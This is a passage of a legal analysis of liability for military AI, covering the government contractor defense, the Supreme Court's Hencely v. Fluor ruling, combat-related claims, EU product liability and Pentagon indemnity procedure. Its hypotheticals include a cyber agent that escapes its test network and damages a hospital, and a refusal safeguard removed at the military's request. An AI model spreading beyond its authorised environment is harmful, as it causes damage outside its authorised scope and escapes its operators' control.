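The circuits also disagree on whether the defense covers civilian contracts. Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues (2026) report in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* that the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have extended it to them, while the Ninth has generally limited it to military equipment.

Much military AI starts as a commercial model. A developer that supplies the Army with the same model it sells to banks resembles the seller of stock helicopters, so the Ninth Circuit's rule would probably deny it the defense. California's state courts apply the defense more broadly, but their rule covers military products that the maker incidentally sells to others, and a general-purpose model is usually a commercial product that the maker also sells to the military. Still, state judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit,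 so the same claim in California could fare differently in federal and state court.

Developers also change models for military customers, and the defense has to be assessed separately for each change. Suppose the Pentagon asks a developer to remove a safeguard that makes the model refuse to rank targets, then reviews and accepts the modified version. If a plaintiff argues that the model should have refused, the developer has about as strong a government contractor defense as an AI case could offer. The defense would not help if the model misread a map because of a flaw that is also in the commercial version. A contract permitting "any lawful use" would not help much either, because it covers what the military may do with the model without specifying how the model should work.

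### Is a model a product at all?

Doubt about whether software is a product also affects the contractor defense. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reported the view that treating AI systems as products is "partially applicable at best" and that AI is better understood as a service.

A developer might welcome that, because a plaintiff suing over a service generally has to prove negligence. But the argument could weaken its government contractor defense, since *Boyle* was about buying equipment. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), which concerned a contractor at a base in Afghanistan, the Supreme Court pointed out this limit and cited a Pentagon warning that *Boyle* did not protect contractors who weren't supplying goods. According to Walsh and colleagues, whether the defense extends to services is still contested.

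A service provider might still rely on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), which protects a contractor sued for doing exactly what the government validly ordered. That protection fits a company that builds a dike to the Army's plan better than one whose model generates responses the government didn't specify.

This problem hardly arises in the training case, but it could in the network case. A developer that calls the cyber agent a service to avoid strict liability might have to defend a negligence claim without *Boyle*.

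### Approving a machine that nobody designed line by line

Koesters and Lemons expect all three conditions to be harder to meet for AI, partly because specifications tend to be functional. An Army contract might require a vehicle to "detect and stop for personnel" without describing how, much as the air conditioner's buyer specified the cooling capacity and left the rest to the manufacturer.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as the design feature. For a hatch, it is the direction it opens. A neural network has millions or billions of numerical settings that it learns from data rather than from an engineer. People choose the training data, the sensors and the threshold, meaning how high the software's confidence score for a person must be before the vehicle brakes. A low threshold makes the vehicle stop for bushes, and a high one makes it miss people. An Army officer who studies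 the test results and picks a threshold has made the kind of choice between safety and effectiveness that the defense protects. If the developer alone chose the training images, a claim that they included too few soldiers in camouflage should survive the defense.

How broadly a court describes the feature could decide the case. If the court describes it as "person detection", a thorough Army review of the detector may be enough, but if it describes it as "detection of people lying down", the review must have covered that specifically. The Fifth Circuit's approach somewhat favors the developer because it does not require specifications to address the specific defect. But *Hencely* describes *Boyle* as generally not barring claims when the specifications were "silent as to the complained-of defect", which favors the victim. The Supreme Court may not have meant to change the test with that phrase,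 but plaintiffs will rely on it.

The Army's mixed-reality headset shows how a large, software-heavy purchase can lack precise requirements. Skubisz-Gonzalez's *Has the law of products liability kept up* describes a 2022 audit of the $21.88 billion program. The audit found that the product description had no measure of user acceptance, the Army's only test of whether the system was acceptable. In 2025 the contract passed from Microsoft to the defense company Anduril, which took over the software while Microsoft continued to supply hardware. If the interaction between the software and hardware caused an injury, it would be unclear which company should be liable and whether either had specifications precise enough for the defense.

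### Conforming on average

Conformity is a statistical question for an AI model, rather than a yes-or-no question as it is for a hatch. Suppose the contract requires the vehicle to detect the person in at least 99 percent of 1,000 test images. A model that misses ten people passes, even if those ten are the only soldiers shown lying down.

After a death, the developer would say, probably correctly, that the product met its specification. The fault isn't a manufacturing defect under the *Getz* test, because every vehicle carries an identical copy of the model. A corrupted file on one vehicle would be different. So the dispute would return to approval, and to whether the Army had accepted this weakness or only an average performance figure that concealed it.

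Passing a test may also prove less than it seems to. To be 95 percent confident that a system detects at least 99 percent of people, testers need about 300 detections in a row without a miss. For 99.9 percent, they need about 3,000. Both figures hold only if the test conditions resemble those in which soldiers will encounter the vehicle.

Developers update AI software often, and a new version can be better overall but worse at a particular task. The Army's approval of the version it tested may not cover the version running when an accident happens. A developer could ask the Army to review each update or to approve a fixed procedure for testing updates. *Lewis* suggests that continued purchases can also count as approval, but only if the Army knows about the defect, and it can't know about a new defect in an update that nobody has reviewed.

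A developer that discovers a safer version of its model keeps its defense if it leaves the approved version in place and tells the Army about the danger. Installing the safer version without approval may reduce accidents but leaves the company more exposed to liability if one happens. Quick government review would remove much of the conflict between safety and legal protection.

### The advantage of not knowing

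The *Boyle* majority included the warning condition because, with only the approval and conformity conditions, a manufacturer that discovered a danger would have an incentive to hide it. Telling the government might lose it the contract, while silence would bring no liability. Under the warning condition, a company that conceals a known danger loses the defense.

However, the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million test of whether its vehicle can detect people in falling snow. If the test reveals a problem, the developer must tell the Army or lose its defense, and the Army may then cancel the order or insist on a $20 million repair. If the developer skips the test and someone dies in the snow, it can truthfully say that it didn't know about the problem, and it pays nothing as long as it meets the other two conditions. Under ordinary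 negligence law, a jury would ask whether a careful company would have run the test.

Brennan saw this in 1988, objecting that the defense would hold however blatant the defect was, "so long as the contractor missed it".

The Supreme Court majority rejected a stricter Eleventh Circuit rule, which would have protected a contractor only if it had played little or no part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks, disclosed the alternatives it reasonably knew about, and received clear authorization to go ahead. The Court conceded that this "may represent a perfectly reasonable tort rule", but thought it a poor way to protect government decisions, which in its view deserve respect no matter who drew up the design. It also did not want to discourage companies from helping with design by putting them at risk of liability unless they found every defect.

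This is a good reason not to require contractors to find every danger, but it doesn't explain why they should keep the defense after failing to run a cheap and obvious test. A rule covering dangers that a reasonable supplier would have discovered would have been a middle course. The gap between what a supplier knows and what it should have discovered is probably wider for AI than for helicopters, because a developer can discover most of a model's failures only by testing for them.

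Other pressures discourage deliberate ignorance. One is the approval condition, because a government review without serious test results may be a rubber stamp. The Army can also write the tests into the contract, so that a developer that skips one fails to conform. Koesters and Lemons point to the False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue over false statements to the government. Claims about a model's accuracy, its rate of invented answers or its human oversight could lead to such suits, so a company needs evidence for what it claims. A developer with civilian customers also faces ordinary negligence law, which should encourage it to test the underlying model, though not the features it adds only for the military.

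A developer may be unable to see how its model performs on a classified network, so it can remain unaware of failures without deliberately avoiding the information. The military may then know more about the failures than the developer does. That would satisfy the warning condition, as it did in *Lewis*, where the Air Force understood the corrosion better than the companies did.

### The training case

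The soldier's family can sue the company that built the autonomous vehicle and the developer of its driving software. Under California's jury instruction, jurors consider whether the defendant itself contracted with the United States. That could make the government contractor defense harder to establish for a developer that only licensed software to the vehicle maker, although the defense protected a subcontractor in *Lewis*.

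Suppose the soldier was lying in long grass. The outcome would depend on what the records show.

| Evidence | Likely effect on the developer's defense |
|---|---|
| The Army required the vehicle to stop for people and left the method to the developer | Fails, because the Army did not approve the feature |
| The Army saw that the vehicle often missed people lying down, rejected an extra heat sensor and ordered it anyway | Succeeds |
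| The developer's own tests showed the weakness, and it did not tell the Army, which had no other way of knowing | Fails, because there was no warning |
| An update after approval caused the fault, and the Army never reviewed it | Probably fails, because the software no longer conformed |
| The vehicle maker fitted one camera at the wrong angle | Does not cover the vehicle maker's mistake, which is a manufacturing defect |

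The facts in the first row are the most likely, because AI requirements tend to describe results. The family should get past the defense on those facts. The developer would argue that months of joint testing amounted to approval, and it might persuade a jury if the tests had included soldiers on the ground. If they had not, the developer would be much like the contractor in New Orleans, which made the important choice itself even though its work went through a long review.

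A family that gets past the defense still has to prove that the software was defective or the developer careless, and that a better system would have stopped in time. The developer will blame the Army for letting soldiers lie in the path of a driverless truck. In some states the jury can assign part of the fault to the Army, which would reduce the family's award even though the Army pays nothing. But after a February 2026 Supreme Court decision about the *Yearsley* defense, Walsh and colleagues expect more cases to go through evidence-gathering and trial before any appeal. A developer that fails to get the case dismissed early therefore has a reason to settle.

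A lawsuit over a second accident could end differently. If the Army investigates the first death, learns that the vehicle fails to detect people lying down, adds a line to the manual and orders fifty more vehicles, the developer can cite *Lewis* and argue that the Army has now approved the defect. The second family might then receive only the standard service benefits, even though the defect was the same.

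## Step three: claims arising from combat after Hencely v. Fluor

Contractors have another defense when the harm happens in war. The combatant activities exception protects only the government, but in 1992 a federal appeals court used it to block a suit against companies. Other courts later widened that protection until it covered almost anything a contractor did alongside troops in a war zone. In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* that those courts had gone too far. The ruling's effect on people harmed by military AI depends on whether a model's mistake counts as the military's own act when the military chose to use the model.

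### The makers of Aegis

The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis air defense system. They argued that design defects had contributed to the ship's crew mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter. This is the closest American case to a suit over AI targeting, since it involved a computerized system, a wrong identification and a human who gave the order to fire.

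The families lost in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), where the Ninth Circuit explained that the usual purposes of tort law do not fit combat. The threat of damages makes people careful, but Congress did not want troops to be cautious when boldness might save them. It would be odd to compensate the few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others. And few Americans would want to punish service members for mistakes they made while defending themselves.

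The court then applied this reasoning to the companies, holding that neither the United States nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people "against whom force is directed" in an authorized military action. Aegis may have been meant to protect American sailors, but not the enemy or people associated with the enemy. The court placed the airliner in that group because it had taken off from a joint civilian and military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not told the ship that it was civilian.

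The argument is weaker for companies than for sailors. An engineer who decides how a console will display an aircraft's altitude isn't in danger and has months to think. The prospect of damages could make that engineer more careful without making anyone on the ship hesitate. The court protected the companies because the Navy had aimed a missile at the victims. It did not ask whether the Navy had approved the features that the families criticized, as the government contractor defense would have required.

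### Interrogators at Abu Ghraib

In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended this protection beyond weapons makers to companies that supply personnel. Titan provided interpreters and CACI provided interrogators at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and Iraqis alleged that the companies' employees had abused them or their relatives there.

The trial judge had protected only contractors whose employees worked under the military's exclusive operational control. Titan qualified but CACI did not, partly because its site manager could forbid interrogations that broke the company's ethics policy. The appeals court protected both companies by two votes to one. It pointed out that the trial judge's test would discourage companies from telling employees to report abuse, because such reporting would count as evidence that the company shared control.

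A similar test would create the same problem for AI. A developer that kept a shutdown control or monitored how a military unit used its model would be sharing control and could therefore lose its protection.

The appeals court ruled that in wartime, federal law overrides state law when a contractor is integrated into combatant activities over which the military keeps command authority. It called this "battle-field preemption". The court did not require a conflict between the contract and a particular state-law duty, as *Boyle* had, because it thought that applying any tort law to a battlefield was itself the conflict. The judges also worried that suits would pull soldiers into depositions, that contractors would pass on their costs to taxpayers, and that the laws of fifty states and the District of Columbia might all apply.

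The court said the Iraqis had other remedies. The government could have prosecuted the companies' employees or enforced its contracts, although it had done neither. The Army could also pay claims. It had paid the lead plaintiff, Haidar Saleh, $5,000, even though its investigation indicated that nobody had interrogated or abused him.

The rule let suits proceed when a contract specified only the results, because the court thought the military could not then be in command of the work. This limit would have mattered for AI, since AI contracts often specify only results.

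### The Bagram bombing

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, South Carolina and neighboring states, adopted the *Saleh* rule in 2014. It later applied the rule to a suit by Winston Hencely, a former Army specialist.

On Veterans Day 2016, Hencely was 20 and stationed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. He saw a man walking toward the start of a 5-kilometer race and tried to question him. The man, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb, detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. It fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

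Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a large military contractor. The Army required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to support the Afghan economy and government. The Army had screened Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. But base rules required Fluor to escort workers like him everywhere except their work sites and to keep them in constant view.

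Army investigators put the main blame on Fluor. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was responsible for Nayeb. Fluor did not fire him for sleeping on the job and disappearing from his work area. He checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb off the base, and nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

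Hencely sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligently supervising Nayeb, letting him have the tools and keeping him employed. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Fluor even though it assumed that the company had broken the Army's instructions. The *Saleh* rule required only that Fluor be working under military command in a war.

### What the Supreme Court held

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Thomas's majority opinion began by noting that no statute or constitutional provision expressly barred the suit. Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, and has done so for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests.

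The majority held that Fluor's remaining defense, under *Boyle*, also failed. *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff complains about. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising Nayeb properly. The majority compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract in *Boyle*, which left the method to the contractor.

The combatant activities exception protects the government's decisions about combat. The majority therefore held that a contractor could receive similar protection only if the challenged action can fairly be seen as "the military's own conduct or decision" and state law conflicts with it. The majority took this wording from a Second Circuit case over a plane crash in Afghanistan. It assumed without deciding that the military's interest in combat could displace state law, so even this narrower defense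 is not secure.

Fluor did not rely on *Yearsley*, a 1940 case about a company that built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, washing away part of a landowner's property. The company owed nothing because it had only carried out its orders, whereas Hencely alleged that Fluor had exceeded its authority.

Fluor and the Trump administration also argued that the Constitution, by giving war powers to Congress and the president, implicitly bars tort suits over contractors' work in a combat zone. The majority answered with cases going back to 1804, when the Court ordered a navy captain to pay for a Danish ship he had seized on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. The president had lacked the power to give those orders. In 1852, the Court upheld a judgment against a colonel who had taken an American merchant's property during the war with Mexico. Since officers could be sued over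 their wartime acts, the majority saw no reason to bar every suit against a contractor.

The Court did not find Fluor liable. It sent the case back, and Hencely still has to prove negligence.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, would have dismissed the suit because war is exclusively a federal matter. Kavanaugh had also been in the majority in *Saleh*. The dissent did not defend the Fourth Circuit's rule. It objected specifically to the use of state law and left open whether a federal tort claim might exist.

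Alito worried that a trial of the contractor would in practice become a trial of the military. Fluor had said it would blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers call this trying an "empty chair", because the party blamed isn't in court. Fluor's lawyers could seek sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about why they had accepted the risk, and jurors might judge the hiring policy. A court might also have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Alito added that contractors who fear lawsuits may hesitate to follow military directions.

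Fluor might also have to pay for the Army's mistakes. Under South Carolina law as Alito described it, a company found partly responsible could owe all the compensatory damages, with no reduction for the Army's share of the blame. A developer in that position would pay for decisions it could neither see nor control. That is unfair, but it doesn't justify denying the victim compensation, because the government could solve the problem by promising to reimburse the company.

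### Did the military order the error?

The strike case differs from Bagram because nobody disobeyed an order. The unit used the targeting software as intended, and an officer approved the strike.

The developer would say that the relatives are really challenging the strike. A missile killed the victims, an officer ordered it, and ordering an attack is the clearest example of the military's own conduct. The military also chose to rely on the software and decided how much human checking to require. Hencely won because Fluor did something the Army had neither ordered nor authorized. Here the Army authorized the use of the model's output, knowing that some of it would be wrong.

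The relatives would answer that the Army ordered correct identifications and never asked for a model that confused farm trucks with rocket launchers, just as it never asked Fluor to let Nayeb walk around alone. Their complaint is about work done in an office long before the strike, such as choosing training images and deciding which tests to run. The developer could have met both the contract and a state-law duty to do that work carefully, so the duty does not conflict with any military decision.

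The relatives have the better argument if the flaw came from the developer's own choices, but not if it came from a choice the military made. Suppose the software scores each vehicle between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be military, and the developer recommends acting only on scores above 0.9. The unit wants more targets, so it lowers the threshold to 0.6. If the victims' vehicle scored 0.7, it was flagged only because the military lowered the threshold. If it scored 0.97 because the training data contained hardly any trucks carrying water tanks, the unit's change made no difference, and the developer would struggle to describe the gap in its data as a military decision.

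The question is harder when the military knew the error rate. Suppose the developer reports that four in every hundred vehicles its software labels as military are civilian, and a commander accepts this because an officer will check each one. A plaintiff who claims that the rate was too high is challenging the commander's judgment about how much risk to civilians was tolerable, and a court would probably dismiss the suit. But the plaintiff could instead claim that most of those civilian vehicles were trucks with water tanks, and that a cheap test would have shown it. That claim challenges the developer's conduct, because the commander never knew about the pattern.

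Breaking the contract would put the developer in an even weaker position. If it agreed to test the model on local vehicles and didn't, or reported better results than it got, the case would look much like *Hencely*. Promising as few safety measures as possible would be a poor way to avoid liability, because under the air conditioner example a contractor can be liable even where the contract contains no instruction on the point. The developer is safest when the military has considered a specific risk and decided in writing to accept it. *Hencely* therefore gives developers another reason, besides the one under *Boyle*, to tell the military about weaknesses.

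The developer can also rely on *Koohi*, which the Supreme Court did not mention. The developer would argue that *Hencely* concerned an injured American soldier whom Fluor was supposed to help protect, while *Koohi* concerned people the military had chosen to attack, to whom nobody owed reasonable care. The relatives would reply that *Koohi*'s rule comes from the same exception that the Supreme Court has now read more narrowly, and that the Navy's decision to fire did not make the design of Aegis a Navy decision. Both readings are plausible. Until a higher court settles this, federal courts in the western states may keep following *Koohi*, so the relatives would do better to sue elsewhere if they can.

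### What still stands in the way

Even if their claims survive preemption, the relatives must still prove negligence, and the developer has an obvious argument that the officer's approval, not its own conduct, caused the harm. The court may also have to apply the law of the country where the strike took place. The majority in *Hencely* did not share Alito's alarm about that, noting that American courts have long applied foreign law, but doing so adds expense and uncertainty.

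Under the political question doctrine, courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. *Koohi* held, with one of the three judges disagreeing, that the doctrine did not bar the airliner suit, partly because a court that awards damages is not telling the military what to do. The Ninth Circuit could find no appellate decision dismissing a suit against a private party on this ground, but later courts dismissed such suits. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root Services* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit refused to hear the case of a soldier injured when a contractor's truck crashed in a military convoy in Iraq, because the military had controlled the convoy's speed, route and spacing. *Hencely* was about preemption and did not overrule such cases, so developers will probably rely on them more. A suit over training data should be less vulnerable to this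 defense than one over how an officer used the software.

The state secrets privilege may be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs in AI cases than it was for Hencely, who could rely on an Army report describing Fluor's failures. The relatives in the strike case would need the software's version history, the scores it produced and the video the officer saw, all of which may be classified. The government had not ruled out claiming the privilege even in Hencely's case. Claiming it in an AI case could end a suit that *Hencely* would otherwise allow. The privilege can also hurt developers, since the withheld record may be the one showing that an officer ignored a warning.

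### Suits under federal and European law

Some victims can avoid the dispute over state law by suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. CACI, which escaped the state-law claims in *Saleh*, faced such a suit from other Abu Ghraib detainees in *Al Shimari v. CACI*, filed in 2008. The first trial ended without a verdict in 2024. That November, a second jury in Virginia found the company liable for its part in the abuse and awarded three men $14 million each. CACI appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which heard the appeal in September 2025.

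The verdict shows that a contractor can be held responsible for what happened in a war zone, but few AI cases would fit the statute. It covers only violations that nations generally recognize and clearly define, such as torture. An accidental misidentification isn't one, however careless the developer was. A developer would be more likely to be liable if it knowingly helped a unit attack civilians. Victims must also show a substantial link to the United States, and courts disagree about which companies can be sued. The D.C. Circuit rejected a claim against Titan under the same statute.

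Detainees face an additional barrier because the Military Commissions Act bars courts from hearing certain suits over their treatment by the United States or its "agents". In *Husayn v. Mitchell* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit under this bar by Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner, against two psychologists who had worked as contractors on his interrogation. According to Courthouse News, the judges reasoned that "agents" must cover more than officers and employees. A company whose model helped interrogators question prisoners could probably use the same bar. It wouldn't apply to the strike case, where the victims were never in custody.

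Europe is moving in the opposite direction for product claims. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies, through the laws of each member state, to products put on the EU market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over a network, while American plaintiffs still face doubt on that point. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive has no general exclusion for military systems.

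So if the training case happened in the Netherlands with a vehicle bought there, the soldier's family might have a stronger claim against the manufacturer than an American family would. The company could defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but an army contract specification is probably not a legal requirement in that sense. The directive offers little to the relatives in the strike case, because neither they nor the product need have any connection with Europe. It also covers only harm to individuals, so it would not compensate a hospital for lost revenue.

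### What Congress could do

Congress can change the American rules at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that *Hencely* has displaced the tests used in the D.C., Third and Fourth Circuits, and lists several ways Congress could respond, which would lead to quite different results in the strike case.

| What Congress does | Likely effect on the relatives' suit against the developer |
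|---|---|
| Nothing, leaving the courts to develop the law | Depends on whether judges see the error as the military's decision |
| Protects contractors in combat even when they break their contracts | Fails, whatever the developer did wrong |
| Protects contractors in combat unless they break their contracts | Fails unless the developer broke a contract term |
| Protects only contractors following specific commands | Can proceed, because no one commanded the misidentification |
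| Rules out contractor protection based on the combatant activities exception | Can proceed, though the developer could still raise the government contractor defense |

Under the third of these arrangements, liability would depend almost entirely on the wording of the contract. A developer could be sued for failing to test its model on civilian vehicles only if it had promised to do so. Lawmakers who chose this option would need to require basic safety terms in the contracts, or they would reward companies for leaving them out.

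The law on atomic weapons tests offers another model, which makes the United States the defendant in place of the contractor. A similar law for AI would turn the strike victims' difficult suit into a hopeless one unless Congress also lifted the government's own immunity.

Congress does not seem to be in a hurry to make such a change. The annual defense bill would be a natural place for it, but the acquisition titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), as their committees reported them in June, list no section on contractors' liability to injured people. The House later passed its version by 216 votes to 212, and the CHRO Association expected a final bill in November or December (*NDAA buyback fight moves to the Senate*). In October,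 when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the two chambers were still reconciling their versions, so negotiators had time to add a provision.

The House committee's bill could still affect AI lawsuits by creating evidence. It calls for a report on the civilian harm investigation into the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, the girls' school in Minab, and for a pilot program on technology to better authenticate and attribute human authorization of "consequential actions". A reliable record of who approved a strike would help a developer argue that the military made the decision. If the record also included what the software showed the officer, it would help the victims' relatives argue that the mistake began with the developer.

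## Step four: government indemnity for unusually hazardous risks

A developer that loses or settles an injury suit will want the military to reimburse it. It may have a good argument, since the military chose the system, decided how to use it and perhaps overruled the developer's advice. But American courts have refused to infer a promise of reimbursement from circumstances like these. The developer needs an express clause in its contract, and only a few senior officials can approve one with no upper limit on reimbursement.

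### What happens without a clause

The ejection-system maker in *Stencel* (1977) blamed the government's specifications and components for the malfunction that injured the pilot. The Supreme Court refused reimbursement without deciding whether that was true. It reasoned that veterans' benefits set an upper limit on what the government owes for a soldier's injury, whether the claim comes from the soldier or the supplier.

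Two chemical companies, Hercules and Thompson, tried contract law instead and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Between 1964 and 1968 they supplied the military with Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam to destroy the enemy's cover and food. Thompson produced it under the Defense Production Act, which let the government force the company to fill the order under threat of fines. The military prescribed the formula and told the companies to identify the contents of each drum only by a three-inch orange band.

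Veterans later sued nine manufacturers over dioxin, a toxic byproduct. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two had together spent more than $9 million on their defense. Nearly 300 veterans who had left the class action continued their suits and lost, and the appeals court upheld that result solely on the government contractor defense. The companies had settled four years before *Boyle* established the defense nationally.

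Hercules and Thompson argued that the government had warranted its specifications and so had to bear the consequences. They relied on a 1918 decision about a dry dock, which held that a builder is not responsible for defects in the government's plans. The Court replied that the warranty means only that a contractor who follows the plans can complete the work. It does not cover later claims by other people.

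Thompson also argued that the government had impliedly promised an indemnity by compelling production, dictating the specifications and knowing more about the hazards. The Court rejected this by six votes to two, mainly because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. The Court reasoned that a contracting officer would have known this and would not have made an open-ended promise. Congress had also passed detailed laws allowing indemnities in certain cases, and those laws would be pointless if an indemnity could arise without being written down. The Defense Production Act does protect a company from liability for obeying an order, but the Court read that as immunity only, so the Act does not require the government to reimburse a company that is held liable anyway.

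Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, would have let the companies try to prove that the government had implicitly promised to indemnify them. The companies alleged that the government knew the herbicide was dangerous and did not tell them. A supplier cannot charge for a risk it doesn't know about, so Breyer thought the parties might have meant the government to bear it. This argument would help few AI developers beyond those whose models' failures had shown up only on a classified network.

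Under *Hercules*, if a developer removes a safeguard because the Pentagon insists and the government contractor defense then fails, that instruction alone does not entitle the developer to any reimbursement from the government.

### The two legal authorities

Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make and change contracts without regard to the usual contracting laws when doing so would help national defense. Executive Order 10789 gave the Pentagon that power the same year, but only within the limits of appropriated money. In 1971 Executive Order 11610 removed that limit for indemnities against risks that a contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The government can therefore make the open-ended promise that Thompson wanted, if an official with the authority to do so signs it.

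Congress hears little about these promises. The *FAR Overhaul*, the current version of the general federal procurement rules, requires an agency to notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days before using this law to commit more than $150 million, but it exempts indemnities. Before the Defense Department indemnifies technology that could qualify for protection under the SAFETY Act, an anti-terrorism law, the Secretary of Defense must consider that protection and find the indemnity necessary.

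The other authority is older and narrower. Section 3861 of Title 10, in the U.S. Code's *Research and development contracts*, lets a military department indemnify a contractor under "any contract" for research or development, but only for injury and property claims that arise from the "direct performance" of the contract. The money can come from the contract's funds, other available research funds or a special appropriation.

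The words "direct performance" could matter a great deal for AI. If an autonomous vehicle hits someone during a trial that the research contract called for, the harm plainly arises from performing the contract. If the Army uses the finished software two years later and someone dies, the connection to the contract is much weaker, and the developer would do better to seek indemnity under Public Law 85-804. A contract that mixes research with other work can use both authorities, but Public Law 85-804 then covers only what section 3861 cannot.

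### Current rule numbers

The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, so older guides may give the wrong references. The general procedure for requesting indemnity is still at section 50.104-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the standard clause is still 52.250-1. *FAR Revisions for Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, says the rewrite of this part mainly made the language plainer and left the substance unchanged.

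On February 1, 2026, the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) moved the Pentagon's own rules for research indemnities from section 235.070 of the department's supplement to section 235.174. The department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 50* (2026), which took effect the same day, still cites the old number. The Army's supplement still cites the statute as section 2354, its number before 2022. The research clauses kept their numbers, 252.235-7000 for fixed-price contracts and 252.235-7001 for contracts that reimburse costs.

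All these changes rest on temporary instructions to contracting officers. Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the government proposed permanent versions of twenty FAR parts in June 2026.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the cyber agent in the network case wants an indemnity before the military tests the agent.

The company's request to the contracting officer must first define the risk by identifying the danger and explaining how the work exposes the company to it. *Defense Contracting* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives a good example of a careful definition. For its Space Launch System rocket and Orion spacecraft, NASA specified which periods of a mission and which dangers the indemnity covered. The dangers included energized propellants and collisions with other people's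 property. The cyber developer might define its risk as damage the agent causes by spreading to any computer outside the test network, from the start of the test until the unit confirms that it has deleted every copy.

A company officer must then sign a statement listing all insurance that applies to the risk, including limits, deductibles and exclusions. The request must also cover the price and availability of more insurance. The indemnity pays only what insurance and other sources do not. For example, if claims come to $200 million and the developer has a policy that pays $50 million above a $5 million deductible, the developer pays $5 million, the insurer $50 million and the government $145 million. If the developer later cuts its insurance, the government's share does not grow. The approving official can also require the company to keep a certain amount of protection. The amount that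 the developer and its insurers must cover before the indemnity pays therefore depends on what insurers will sell and what the official requires. For a risk that nobody insures, it could be close to nothing.

The contracting officer then reviews the request with help from lawyers and program staff, and can reject it or send it upward with a recommendation. A favorable recommendation must include statements that the indemnity would help the national defense, that the company could face liability beyond the financial protection reasonably available to it, and that the contractor is "complying with applicable Government safety requirements". For a missile maker, those requirements include a large body of rules about explosives, but very few may apply to a cyber agent, in which case its developer can comply without doing anything extra.

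Under Public Law 85-804, only the head of the department or, at the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment can approve the request. Lower-ranking officials, such as a deputy assistant secretary of the Navy, can decide Section 3861 requests. The Missile Defense Agency told GAO that its reviews take three to six months, and the Air Force estimated eight months to a year. AFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, part of the Army's procurement supplement, requires that a research request arrive at least 30 working days before the Army invites bids. AI developers may replace a model in less time than these reviews take. A definition of the risk tied to a named version could leave the next version without cover, so a developer should describe the activity instead.

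The indemnity takes effect only when the contracting officer writes the clause and the definition of the risk into the contract. A company that wants to add it to an existing contract has to ask before final payment. Subcontractors are covered only if the contracting officer approves their cover in writing, so a developer whose model is part of a prime contractor's platform may have no indemnity even when the prime contractor does. A developer that replaces another partway through a contract would need its own approval.

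If the agent escapes and the hospital sues, the developer must promptly notify the contracting officer, hand over the relevant papers and follow the government's directions. The government may take control of the defense. Before the government pays, the head of the agency must decide that the amount is just and reasonable. The government can pay the hospital directly, which would help if the developer had run out of money.

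Indemnity does not make the hospital's suit easier to win. If the government controls the defense, it has a strong financial reason to raise *Boyle*, dispute causation and invoke the state secrets privilege. It is also unclear which of the hospital's losses the indemnity covers. The standard clauses cover death, injury, and damage to property or loss of property or its use. The cost of restoring computers should qualify, and perhaps the loss of their use for some weeks, but a claim purely for lost revenue may not.

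### What GAO's audit found

GAO asked seven parts of the Pentagon about indemnity requests in fiscal years 2008 to 2022. Four had received requests, about 348 in total, including 281 at the Navy. The Navy took more than 3.6 million contract actions in roughly the same period, so indemnity is rare. The four parts confirmed 328 approvals and no denials. A few requests were pending, and the Navy lacked information on the outcome of some others. There may be no confirmed denials because companies mostly ask when they expect approval, or because officials negotiate requests until they can accept them.

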